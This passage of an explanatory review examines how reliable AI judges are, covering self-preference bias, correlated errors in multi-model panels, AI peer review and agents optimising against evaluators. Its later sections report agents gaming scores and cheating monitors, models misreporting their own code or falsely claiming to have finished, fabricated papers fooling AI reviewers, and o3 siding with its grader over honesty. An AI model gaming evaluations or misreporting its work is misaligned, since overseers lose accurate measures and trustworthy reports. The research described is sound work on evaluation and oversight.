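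Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, replaced the experts with two models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' responses to 100 everyday requests on a ten-point scale. If the average scores of two responses differed by no more than 0.25, the pair counted as equal in quality. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own response and an equal one from another model, once in each order, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline from pairs in which neither response was the judge's own:

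self-preference = rate of choosing its own response − rate of choosing a given response between two other models'

| Judge | Chooses its own | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

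(Small mismatches come from rounding.)

Of 20 models, eight favored their own responses, nine favored other models' and three showed no clear preference. Seven couldn't reliably pick the better of two responses even when the gap in quality was large, so their preferences mean little. Among the other 13, six favored their own responses, four favored others' and three were roughly neutral. Better models weren't reliably fairer. Self-preference is evidently common, but some judges have the opposite bias.

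The exact figures are less certain than they look. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same response, more than twice the gap that counted as equal. Three experts who grouped the responses by quality agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs, though Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen difficult pairs. The researchers intend the baseline to remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, but because it averages over many other models' styles, a judge that scores long answers higher and also writes them would still appear to favor itself.

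Whether this counts as self-preference depends partly on how the term is defined. The judge's own model gets an unfair advantage either way, but if the cause is a preference for a style of writing, the judge will also favor other models that write in that style, including one that learned it through preference leakage.

How much a model favors its own responses also seems to depend on how it is prompted. Yang and colleagues had four biased judges compare responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took a majority vote. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, though most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose self-preference fell by 69.9%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

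### Bad judgment that looks like bias

A judge may choose its own wrong answer over a correct one because it cannot tell which is correct, rather than because it favors itself. This is most likely on questions it has already got wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by taking questions the judge got wrong and measuring the probability that it votes for its own wrong answer over a correct one. It then repeats the measurement with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counts only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

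| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 points |

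(The middle column follows from the other two.)

When the researchers applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 37,448 comparisons in total, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. None remained in the rerun of the 2024 summary experiment, where GPT-4 was more likely to vote for another model's inferior summary than for its own. Several larger models still showed clear self-preference, including the first two in the table, although the mathematics result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 questions.

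The control isn't perfect either. For the summaries, another model, GPT-5, decided which were inferior, and two summaries can both lose to a third without being equally bad. GPT-4's large negative figures might mean that the substitute summaries were better than its own. This is less of a problem on questions with definite answers, where the researchers repeated the test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the conclusions held.

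This finding reduces the concern about self-preference, but it doesn't show that the judges are reliable. Qwen2.5-72B still gave another model's wrong answer a 34% chance of beating the correct one. The control subtracts this error because it is unrelated to authorship, but the error still affects anyone who uses the judge. In these experiments, most of what earlier researchers had taken for favoritism was poor judgment on questions that the judge couldn't answer. Barring models from grading themselves would leave most of the problem in place, since a different judge that fails on the same questions would be no better.

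Hiding the author's name probably wouldn't help much. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated code much the same when told it was their own, which suggests that the name matters less than the content. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs* describes a test in which a reviewer sees identical code each time and only the coding agent's name changes, so any difference in the verdicts must come from the name. But this test can't detect a preference for a familiar style, because the code never changes.

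The latest evidence also points to small effects. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favored stories by models with their own character or from their own family. The standard a judge had learned therefore seems to have mattered more than who wrote the story. Judging stories is a matter of taste, so the result may not apply to research, where a judge can be plainly wrong.

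Earlier work found that models predict their own behavior better than other models can, so a monitor might understand a model unusually well if both were built from the same base model. But it might also have inherited the same dispositions and blind spots. The possible advantage motivated Garg's experiment, but belonging to the same family didn't help a judge recognize the author's character. There was therefore no sign of extra insight that might have made up for the risk of shared blind spots.

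## Does a panel of different models solve the problem?

Some evaluators have several models vote, hoping that judges from different developers will correct one another's mistakes. A vote removes mistakes that only a minority of the panel makes, so it does little about those that most of the models share. The evidence so far suggests that a panel of eight or nine different models is equivalent to about two or three independent judges or human reviewers.

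### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for panels goes back to the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and the voters are equally accurate, are right more than half the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows. The probability approaches 100%.

Suppose that three judges are each right on 80% of items. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

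0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

With nine such judges, the majority would be right 98.0% of the time.

These gains depend on the judges making independent mistakes. In the table, each of the three judges is wrong on 20 of 100 items, and only the overlap between their mistakes changes.

| How the mistakes overlap | Items the majority gets wrong | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10.4 | 89.6% |
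| All three fail on the same 10 items, and their other mistakes are independent | 13.1 | 86.9% |
| All three fail on the same 20 items | 20 | 80% |
| Exactly two judges make each mistake | 30 | 70% |

In the second row, every judge gets the same ten items wrong, so the majority can't get above 90% no matter how many judges of this kind vote. In the last row, the panel does worse than any of its members. This happens if the first and second judges are both wrong on ten items, the first and third on ten others, and the second and third on ten more, because the majority is then wrong on all thirty.

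### Nine judges with the information of two

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the mistakes of language model judges overlap. The panel had nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much older GPT-4o.

The main task was language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "two children are playing football" doesn't imply "the children are outdoors", because they could be in a sports hall. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of the datasets MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judge instead picks the more plausible of two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as the correct answer. People disagreed a lot on a third of the items in each sample, so the samples were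 harder than usual.

Kohli marked each judge's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between the errors of each of the 36 pairs of judges. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391.

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys converts this correlation into a number of judges. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's errors, k the number of judges and r the mean correlation. The variance of the panel's average error is:

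σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

This is because the variance of the sum contains k variances and k × (k − 1) covariances, each of which averages r × σ², and taking the average divides the total by k². For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would carry the same information as the panel:

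n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For Kohli's panel:

n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

As the number of judges, k, grows, the number of effective votes, n, approaches 1/r, which is about 2.6 here. Five judges provide 1.96 effective votes, and a hundred would provide only 2.52.

This ceiling applies only if the added judges' errors are as correlated as the current panel's are on average. Correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. By the same formula, the least correlated pair is equivalent to 1.72 independent judges, slightly more than three average members of the panel (1.68). Choosing judges whose errors overlap less may therefore help more than adding judges, but identifying them requires reference labels.

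The effective number doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. In the invented example, the majority is right 86.9% of the time in the second row, where the correlation is 0.44, but 70% of the time in the last row, where the correlation is 0.38. Kohli therefore also compared the panel's actual accuracy with a simulation in which the judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently.

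| Task | Effective number of judges | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

RewardBench tests whether a judge can choose the better of two responses, so it is the closest of the four tasks to how judges are ordinarily used. The best single judge beat the panel on RewardBench and two of the other tasks. On MNLI, the panel led by 0.2 points, which is well within the noise.

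Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, they were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli calculates that independent judges would be wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts.

Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94, and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

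### Hard items or shared habits

Judges might fail on the same items because those items are hard. To account for this, Kohli's simulation sorted items into three levels of difficulty by how much people disagreed about them. On MNLI, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. With ten levels, 66% to 87% of the gap remained unexplained, depending on the dataset.

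*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 27,842 test items. The median CAPA, Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity between models, was 0.498. Adjusting for each item's difficulty left a median correlation of −0.018, which is practically zero. A newer test of ten models did find a small remaining correlation between model families.

I think Kohli and Zinner disagree mostly about what counts as difficulty. Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed, while Zinner used an item-response model, which estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has learned the same wrong rule, Zinner's method will rate an item that depends on that rule as difficult, even if people find it easy. Zinner's result therefore gives little reason to trust a panel more, because the majority will be wrong on that item whichever explanation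 is right.

### Counting the votes differently

A plain majority vote gives the best judge no more weight than the worst. Kohli tried several other ways of counting votes. One standard method, Dawid-Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without reference labels. It scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the plain vote, probably because it counts agreement on shared errors as evidence of accuracy. It did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel.

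Weighting the judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised the MNLI score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A method that also accounted for how much the judges' errors overlapped closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench, but it did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

At least one of the nine judges was right on all but 51 of the MNLI items, so anyone who knew which judge to trust on each item could have scored 94.9%. But the reliable judge changes from item to item, and giving each judge a fixed weight across the dataset can't account for that.

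### Better than average, worse than the best

Panels became popular partly because of a 2024 paper by Verga and colleagues, who proposed replacing one large judge with several smaller models from different families. According to Kohli, the panel outperformed single large judges across six datasets, in a comparison with the average individual judge.

Kohli's own results are compatible with that. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was clearly better than picking one of them at random. A panel can beat its average member because voting removes some individual mistakes, but still score below its best member because weaker judges sometimes outvote the best one.

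The comparison with the best judge is also a little unfair to panels, since identifying the best judge requires reference labels. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Somebody who chose Claude because of its SNLI score would have got 68.3% on MNLI, nearly four points below the panel. When a task has no labels, using a panel is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a bad judge.

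Kohli's tasks are very different from evaluating research, however. All four involve short texts and a choice between two or three answers, and the "correct" answer to some language-inference items is the one that slightly more people preferred. Reviewing a paper also involves deciding what to look at, which gives reviewers more ways to differ and more ways to overlook the same thing. Some of the models are old too, though newer ones won't necessarily be more independent, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

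### Eight model reviewers and 1,404 papers

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had eight models review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025, and compared the results with the records of the human reviewers. The models came from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi.

Individual models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as the human reviewers' scores agreed with one another, and Kimi K3 did best. But averaging the scores of eight models helped much less than averaging those of eight people would have. The whole panel scored papers about as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

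That roughly agrees with Kohli's result. If one model provides as much information as one person, and people's errors are independent, the formula for the effective number gives a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 between the models. But people's errors also overlap somewhat, so the true correlation between the models is probably higher.

A panel of eight models, equivalent to 2.4 to 3.0 reviewers, would be a poor replacement for the people who reviewed papers for ICLR 2026. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the conference received 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers, or about 3.9 per paper. But for an author who has no reviewers yet, the equivalent of two or three is a lot to get from a few model calls.

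Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more diverse set of models, prompts about weaknesses the models had missed, and instructions that discouraged conformity. None of them made the reviewers' judgments independent while also improving the panel's scores. The researchers consider model reviews useful for raising concerns but advise against letting a panel score papers without a person involved.

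### What the missed weaknesses leave out

Even with all eight reviews combined, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This range covers only problems that people noticed, so it doesn't measure how many problems the panel misses overall. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), a news report on the study, points out that the main measure gives no credit for concerns that only the models raised.

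Suppose human reviewers list ten weaknesses in a paper. The panel mentions six of them and also discovers that test data leaked into training, which the reviewers overlooked. By this measure the panel missed 40%, even though it found the most serious fault. The measure also assumes that everything the reviewers wrote was worth finding. Newsroom America notes that the study measures agreement with recorded human judgments, not scientific truth, and King and Worthington found that human reviewers do make false claims. A panel that rightly left out such a claim would get a worse score.

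In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a single human reviewer covered only 27% of the pooled human concerns about ICLR papers, compared with 52% for a GPT model. For papers in *Nature Communications*, the figures were 14% and 33%. The GPT model had an advantage because it raised a median of 36 concerns per review, against 11 for people, and most of the gap disappeared after the researchers controlled for length. A panel that covers 53% to 67% of human concerns therefore does much better than one person, but a fairer comparison would be with several people writing equally long reviews.

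Models may be able to find some of the missing weaknesses even though they don't report them. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) generated large pools of concerns about ten ICLR papers. Independent samples covered 44.9% of the issues in the historical reviews. When the system removed duplicates and generated new concerns to replace them, coverage rose to 78.7%, but this took 3.6 times as many requests. Ten papers is a small test, but a single system could evidently find many more issues than its first answers contained.

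The difficulty then is choosing which concerns to show the author. Someone who knew the historical reviews could pick 32 concerns from a pool of 256 without losing any coverage (79.3%, weighted by seriousness). Automatic selectors that had only the paper kept 40% to 44%. Running more reviewers doesn't solve this, because it makes the list longer.

The human reviews aren't entirely independent of the models either. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* uses labels from a detector that classified 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that reviews of the same paper have become more alike in content, even among those that a detector doesn't flag. Wei and colleagues' records end in 2025, but some of the later human reviews in them could contain model-written criticism. That would make the reviewers seem more similar to the models,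 and to one another, than they would be on their own.

### Agreement after discussion

Conference reviewers usually read one another's reviews and the authors' reply. A senior researcher, called an area chair, then weighs everything and recommends a decision. Wei and colleagues had models go through the same stages. After the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The errors they shared persisted into the final decision.

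In a separate experiment, nine models acted as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read model-written reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the human reviews. In one case, they unanimously accepted a paper that the conference had rejected, although most of them rejected it after reading the human reviews. Part of the difference is expected, since the real area chairs had also read the human reviews. But anyone who saw only the nine matching verdicts would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

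Human reviewers also converge. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes an experiment with constructed grant-review panels, in which members of the same panel agreed more after discussion while different panels agreed less. Each panel seems to have settled on its own view, perhaps that of whoever argued best. If discussion had brought everyone closer to the right answer, the panels should also have moved closer to one another.

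### When a second judge helps

A second or third judge is most useful in a vote if its skill is comparable to the first one's. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. The majority is right if the best judge and at least one other are right, or if the best judge is wrong and both others are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 ≈ 79%

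Adding the two weaker judges lowers the panel's accuracy by 11 points, even though both are better than chance and fully independent. Each would have to be right at least 75% of the time for the vote to match the best judge alone. For six of the nine judges in Kohli's panel, removing that judge alone raised accuracy on MNLI.

Models can differ widely in skill. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 published articles. Of four models tested, the weakest found 17.0% of the flaws and the strongest found 60.5%. The models also differed over the original articles, which had all passed review at journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. One recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all of them.

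A weak reviewer can still contribute if the panel pools all reviewers' findings instead of voting on them. If the best and worst of those models missed flaws independently, a panel of the two would find 67% of the flaws by following up anything either model reported, but 10% if it required both to report a flaw. Pooling, which Song's mixed pair of reviewers used, also combines the false alarms.

Giving evaluators separate evidence probably matters more than using models from different developers. An evaluator that reruns the code gets information that readers of the paper don't have, while three models that read the same misleading table are likely to make the same mistake. *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (Zinner, 2026) tested something similar by asking eight AI systems to repair corrupted records. When all eight received the same corrupted version instead of different ones,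 their average failure rate hardly changed (59.2% to 59.9%), but the share of records that all eight failed to repair rose from 4.6% to 7.0%. The study didn't meet its own criteria for a confirmed result, so this is only suggestive. In Zinner's earlier study, however, switching to a different model helped more than giving the same model a different route to the evidence.

The judges should also give their verdicts before seeing anyone else's. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right on 90.9% of the items where it was unanimous and 63.1% of the others, so disagreement was a fairly good guide to which items a person should check first. If the judges discuss the work before voting, some of that disagreement disappears, and the person may never check the items the panel got wrong.

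## What happens when research is optimised against the evaluator?

The accuracy figures in the earlier sections mostly come from work where somebody makes one attempt and a judge grades it. An AI agent can make hundreds of attempts at the same problem and keep the one with the highest score. That attempt is probably better than average, but the judge has probably also overrated it, so the error rate measured on single attempts no longer applies.

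### The best of 100 attempts

Suppose an agent's attempts have an average true quality of 50 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The judge's error averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 5:

score = true quality + judge error

If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves, the highest-scoring attempt will on average look like this:

| Attempts | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Judge's error on the winner |
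|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 55.4 | +5.4 |
| 100 | 67.7 | 58.9 | +8.9 |

(Small mismatches come from rounding.)

The judge is right on average about a single attempt, but it overrates the top-scoring attempt of 100 by about 9 points. Selecting that attempt is still worthwhile, because it is about 9 points better than a typical one. Selection works less well if the attempts hardly differ in quality. If quality has a standard deviation of 2 and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 5, the top-scoring attempt of 100 is rated 13.5 points above average, but fewer than 2 of those points reflect higher quality.

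If the judge's error is random, grading the winner again will reveal the problem, because the second score will average 58.9. If the error is systematic, revealing it requires measuring quality in another way.

Rare mistakes also matter more. A judge that gives full marks to one worthless attempt in 200 will look excellent on ordinary work. But if an agent makes 150 independent attempts, there is a 53% chance that at least one benefits from this mistake, and that attempt will probably be selected.

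### Weak models as teachers

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents an open research problem. The agents had to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, which is often wrong. This stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that the agents recovered:

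gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

The gains transferred only partly. The agents had developed their methods on a task of predicting which chat responses people prefer, and the researchers then tested two of them on checking mathematics and code. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. They suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the model, so a better implementation might have done more.

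The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they gradually came to use the test set for practice. Some kept the luckiest random seeds, and others exploited patterns in the data or used the scores to work out answers. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to make the tasks resistant to this, but had not predicted these particular tricks. Testing on questions from a different source or difficulty level would normally expose such shortcuts, but some of them still worked. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

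### Ten alignment failures

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on mitigating ten common alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a score instead of doing what the user wants).

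For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, and a monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program tested the result on three to five public benchmarks. The agents could see one another's scores but not the test questions. The score for each benchmark was:

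gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these figures, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only one benchmark. For example, closing 90% of one gap and 40% of another gives √(0.9 × 0.4) = 60%, but closing 90% of one and none of the other gives zero.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). The researchers checked these gains in three ways:

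- **A hidden benchmark.** The agents never learned that it existed. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures.
- **Conversations.** In Petri, an auditing tool, one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every failure and length of conversation.
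- **Larger models.** The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

These results are good evidence that the agents found real improvements. The Petri audits are the cleanest test, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to audit. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the audits, and it may share blind spots with the Claude agents that devised the methods.

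For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the rankings. Lower scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Reported method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

(Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.)

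Almost all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the ranking, as we'd expect if the differences among the top methods were mostly evaluator error. But the researchers acknowledge that four methods for each of two failures are too few to rule out small real gains near the top.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each one. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

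Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best of many attempts from each of several runs, while the people's figure averages six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The people also couldn't test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues say for these reasons that this isn't a direct comparison, and they note that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores inflates the agents' result.

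The experiment does show that agents can find methods worth a closer look for about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But this time Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score directly, so Petri no longer provided an independent check.

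### What the scores didn't penalize

Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team of agents optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second. On a third, the model got worse (−11.9%).

Three more teams each optimised for one benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to help with something harmful. All three raised their own scores, but on average their winning methods did no better on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. A model can also do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing nearly everything, so the researchers had added a check for this. On one benchmark, the methods that the check rejected closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those it accepted. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

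The same thing happened in a week-long run that covered ten kinds of unsafe behavior at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but failed the check on refusals because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check got 21.6. Without the refusal check, the run would have reported more than twice as much progress while producing a less useful model.

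Checks like this help only if they are sensitive enough. In the main experiment, the reported methods lowered scores on a test of following instructions for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. All ten passed because the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be noise, but if scores were equally likely to rise or fall, ten independent results would all be drops only about once in a thousand experiments. The ten results share test questions and some models, so they aren't fully independent, but the methods probably did some damage that the check missed.

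A second monitor looked for cheating after the runs and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted essentially the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. The true number could be higher, since the monitor depends partly on agents writing down what they intend. Catching every cheat wouldn't remove the selection effect, because an agent that makes 150 honest attempts still has 150 chances to get a lucky score.

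### Errors that people don't notice

Benchmarks can measure whether a model gives in to a user's false belief, but much of alignment research has no comparable test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that automating this kind of research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone.

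Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely test a very capable model by putting it where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how far the results carry over. People often get such questions wrong, and their approval may reward an agent for making the same mistakes. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistake, but here somebody might release the dangerous model before that happens.

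Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose that reviewers catch 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, and that a body of research contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. The reviewers catch 82 of the 100. If training reduces the obvious errors to 10 but doesn't change the number of subtle ones, reviewers catch 10 of the remaining 20. The research has improved, but the reviewers' detection rate has fallen from 82% to 50%. If training also doubles the number of subtle errors, because they make results look better, reviewers miss 19 errors, one more than before training.

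Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test.

Correct papers can still lead to a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and each of ten independent papers halves the odds. The probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence. The probability is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5%, roughly 50 times as high.

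Chen and colleagues reply that it is safer to start with failures that have public benchmarks, because fixes are then tested by a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. Their results mostly support this. When agents overfitted to one benchmark, other benchmarks exposed the problem within the experiment, and a mistake in a small test model did no harm.

But the benchmarks still depend on human judgment. People chose them, decided how much loss of other abilities to accept, and thought of checking for excessive refusals. Language models also grade some of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that an agent can't optimize against a failure so new or rare that no benchmark exists for it. They are probably right about where to begin, but success at reducing measurable failures is weak evidence that agents can be trusted with the questions that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

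The opposing argument also has a gap, because Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect AI research to contain more undetected errors than human research but haven't measured whether it does. They cite evidence that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples, but these are errors that somebody caught. To study the ones people miss, they suggest using problems whose answers are known to specialists but not to the people checking the work. Another option is to use finished research projects that are too recent for the agents to have learned the results in training.

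### Persuasive papers and false reports

Research can also score higher because it is better presented. Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that people can trick AI reviewers into giving higher scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, the study behind the report, describes one form of this, "laundering", in which people use AI to rework a paper so that AI reviewers rate it higher although the science hasn't improved.

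The study sampled 60 papers. One critique is that the researchers tested a narrow setup and didn't try simple remedies, such as telling some reviewers to disagree. Judges also don't reward every change of style. In King and Worthington's study, rewriting experts' reviews in Claude's style didn't raise the reviews' ratings. But an author who can rewrite a paper repeatedly only needs to find one version that the reviewer overrates.

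In a more extreme case, the paper describes experiments that never took place. *BadScientist*, by Jiang, Feng and colleagues, tests whether an agent built to write such papers can deceive a system of several model reviewers. Without the code, data or logs, even several reviewers may be unable to tell a consistent fabrication from an honest account.

People can be fooled too, even when a grader has given them the right answer. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark that tempts agents to cheat. The graders flagged some of its solutions, but after skimming the model's explanations, peralice thought the graders were faulty. A closer look showed that the graders were right, because Fable had misreported numbers in its own code, and the differences materially changed how its solutions worked.

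This is one person's account of a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. But if peralice's first impressions had been the reference labels, the graders' correct warnings would have counted as false alarms. Adjusting the graders to match those labels would then have made them worse at catching this kind of cheating.

### When the score becomes a training reward

Choosing the best of many attempts affects only one piece of work, but in reinforcement learning, developers use the scores to change the model itself, making high-scoring behavior more likely. The research-replication system described earlier trains its agents this way, using scores from a rubric. If the judge regularly rewards unsupported conclusions, the agent may learn to write them in later work.

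A model may also learn, more generally, to work out what its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

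| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it had learned the grader wanted, even when leadership wanted the opposite. The tendency to side with the grader also rose during training when averaged over 14 coding evaluations, though the size of the increase varied. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. In a separate test, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, changed its behavior to suit the grader by 33 points on average, compared with 86 points for a copy trained to cheat on tests.

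Højmark and colleagues point out that this makes good evaluation results less informative. A model optimising for honesty and one optimising for a high score will behave identically on an honesty test if the grader rewards honesty, but they may behave differently when no grader is present or when the grader makes mistakes.

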